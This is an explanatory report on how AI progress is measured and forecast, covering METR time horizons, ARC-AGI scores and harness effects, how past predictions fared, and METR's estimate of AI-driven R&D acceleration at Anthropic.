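METR measures AI progress in human working time. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using tasks that METR had timed people doing. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

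To calculate a horizon, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR also uses the curve to find the 80% horizon, the length of task that the model should complete four times out of five.

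The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024, and put o3's at about 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR released an improved version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the new version has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. With the new tasks, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate it would grow 17-fold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months.

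METR revised its calculation in March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. Its 80% horizon rose slightly, from 63 minutes to 70, because the new curve is steeper. With horizons doubling every 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes in 2023, so a correction of that size could not turn the trend into a plateau.

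A bigger problem is that the tests have become too easy. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the few it fails. Time horizons are therefore good evidence against a slowdown up to early 2026, but they provide little evidence either way since then.

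### ARC-AGI, a test from a critic of scaling

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to expose what language models lacked, so rapid progress on them is hard to attribute to a test that favored the models. In December 2024, o3 scored about 76% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Chollet pointed out that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. He concluded that making GPT-4 bigger would not have produced o3's result, and he saw o3 as proof that new ideas mattered more than scale.

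ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles use coloured grids like those in the first version, but many combine several rules or have a rule that changes with the context. In July 2025 Grok 4 scored 16%, then the best result by a leading company's model. In February 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with simple turn-based games and gives the player no instructions. The player has to explore, figure out how the game works and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, watched about 500 members of the public play. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model loses points if it needs more actions than that.

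People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

The best models scored 0.5% or less when the test came out. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% with another.

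#### Why one model has two scores

ARC Prize's Standard harness applies the same rules to every company's model. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it wrote down. In July, OpenAI objected that the harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every action, although the models had learned to rely on it. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a game's record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

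ARC Prize now also reports results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. Astra scored 99.9% with this adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

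With the harness held fixed, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an enormous gain between two models from the same company in one summer. But some of the rise in the headline scores came from people learning how to run the models. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its product. If the vendor's claim is even roughly right, a model released before Astra could already play these games, but tests with the Standard harness didn't show it.

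#### What ARC Prize concluded

ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more actions than people, even in games it could solve, because it would have to explore more. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says its expectation still holds for brute-force methods, but that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

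Its staff also studied how Astra played and found that the model reduced each game to its own compact notation, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. Chollet and Gary Marcus have long argued that AI needs explicit symbols. Astra seems to have produced something like them without anyone building a symbolic system into it. This partly supports their view, but weakens the case for a separate architecture to provide the symbols.

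ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real problems. The results also don't show whether Chollet was right in 2024 to credit new ideas over scale. Without knowing Astra's training compute, outsiders can't tell how much a larger model, more RL or a new method contributed to the score.

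### How the predictions turned out

In December 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said he expected progress to get harder in 2025 because companies had already made the easiest gains, though he did not expect it to stall. The index shows no slowdown in 2025, although the work itself may well have got harder. In August 2025, after GPT-5's disappointing reception, Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than it already was. The best ECI score has since risen by 24 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

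Epoch AI was more careful in May 2025, when it warned that reasoning might improve more slowly once the rapid growth in RL compute ended, perhaps within a year. Eighteen months later, the index shows no sign of a slowdown. But the warning applied only if that growth ended, and outsiders can't tell whether it has.

Sceptics did better when they made predictions about products. Marcus was largely right when he predicted at the start of 2025 that companies would hype AI agents all year but the agents would be far from reliable outside narrow uses. GPT-5.2, the strongest model on METR's tests in December 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that take human experts over six hours, but reached 80% only on tasks that take them less than one hour.

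Amodei's best-known forecast, about programming, was right about the direction but far too early. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. As a claim about the software industry, this was wrong. In October he said the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic. But according to the company's own essay of June 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged there that May, so it is unclear whether Anthropic as a whole had passed 90% even then.

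His Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a vaguer claim at the end of 2024, in a newsletter issue that 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* lists as "OpenAI's O3 means AI progress in 2025 will be faster than in 2024." He was partly right. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 on its own index and to October 2024 on METR's measure, so progress was faster in 2025 than in early 2024. But the change came before Clark wrote, and there was no clear further jump in 2025.

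The most detailed optimistic forecast was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass people at almost everything. It predicted that the best agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was about 75%. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, progress the scenario expected in a year would take about eighteen months.

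Expert panels, by contrast, have tended to underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts gave a median forecast of 14% for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, and the measured score was 33%. The institute cautions that the test's organisers keep adding new problems, so the measured score may not match the forecast question exactly. In these two examples, progress on tests was faster than the median expert expected and slower than *AI 2027* predicted.

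### From test scores to useful work

A sceptic can accept these trends and still doubt that they matter much outside the tests. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, developers did real software tasks with and without AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR also gave some of the same tasks to an AI agent, and reported that the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a review by a person. Automatic tests check whether a program works, but a reviewer also considers whether others can maintain it. RL with verifiable rewards gives a model little practice at satisfying that reviewer.

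Those tools are now nearly two years old, so the 19% is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A newer experiment suggests that the gap has not closed. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether six models could automate its staff's jobs by giving them 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the answer was "not yet". The same newsletter reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty, though a game has a clear winning condition and a research article needs an editor to judge it.

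Reliability is a further obstacle. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so models took roughly a year to go from succeeding half the time on tasks of that length to succeeding four times out of five. An employer may need a much higher success rate than that. By the same fitted curve, Opus 4.6 would complete a five-minute task about 95% of the time, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The curve is least trustworthy for such short tasks, where one or two faulty tasks can lower the estimate, but it shows that a model that usually succeeds can still be far from reliable enough to use without checking its work.

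Estimated gains from AI also get smaller as the measure gets closer to actual AI progress. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which examined the company that autumn, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Engineers who code faster may still have to wait for training runs, meetings or free chips.

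Revenue is better evidence that the models are useful, since customers are spending their own money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up even if neither company grew any faster than before.

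### Why the trends don't identify the cause

Both sides of the scaling debate can cite the acceleration of 2024 as evidence. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which suggests that a new method was responsible. But developers also put rapidly growing amounts of compute into that method, as scaling's supporters would have recommended. The slower progress of models without reasoning doesn't settle the matter, because companies stopped putting their best efforts into those models. The capability index doesn't settle it either, because it measures only how good a model is, and two companies could reach the same score with very different mixtures of model size, data, RL and thinking time.

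A single jump in AI progress, such as the one with Claude Mythos Preview, is hard to explain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether the model was simply much larger than earlier ones, as leaked information about a new tier above Opus suggested. If so, the jump would be a one-off, and progress would return to a slower pace once compute was back on trend. The essay also considers whether Anthropic had tuned its models to its own internal benchmarks, which would make the jump look bigger than it was. Outsiders could not choose between these explanations without compute figures.

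METR's autumn investigation came closest to distinguishing the pace of progress from its causes. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on training compute, staffing and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to people.

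If that is right, few forecasters expected it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and considers the finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Progress can be behind that timeline on benchmarks and ahead of it on this point, but the comparison isn't exact, because *AI 2027* counted only the speed-up in algorithmic progress, while METR measured how fast the finished models improved.

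The doubling is less certain than headlines suggested. METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies between 1.1 and 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR also warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and that its evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers. The estimate also depends on unreleased models, without which Anthropic itself had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. This helps explain why Epoch AI's public index, which covers every company but only released models, stayed close to its old trend until Fable 5.2.

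Even if METR's central figures are correct, they don't mean compute has become unimportant. If the old pace of progress was 1, the new one is 1.9, according to the estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index. If AI assistance caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, it would account for 0.72 of the 1.9, or about 38% of the company's current progress. The rest includes everything that drove progress before, such as the continued growth of training compute. Running the AI assistants also takes a great many chips, which don't count as training compute.

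The finding fits better with methods playing a large role, because research assistants help people find better methods. Suppose methods and compute had each contributed half of the earlier progress, as the central estimates for past years suggest. If compute's contribution stayed the same, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. But "methods" could mean a new training algorithm, better selection of data, thousands of new RL tasks or software that uses each chip's time more efficiently. Sutskever would call only a new algorithm a return to research.

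Anthropic knows more about what drove the speed-up than has been published. It had the right to redact confidential information from METR's report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that revealing them would give other developers a roadmap. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but said it was not confident of this because it had changed its mind several times during the investigation.
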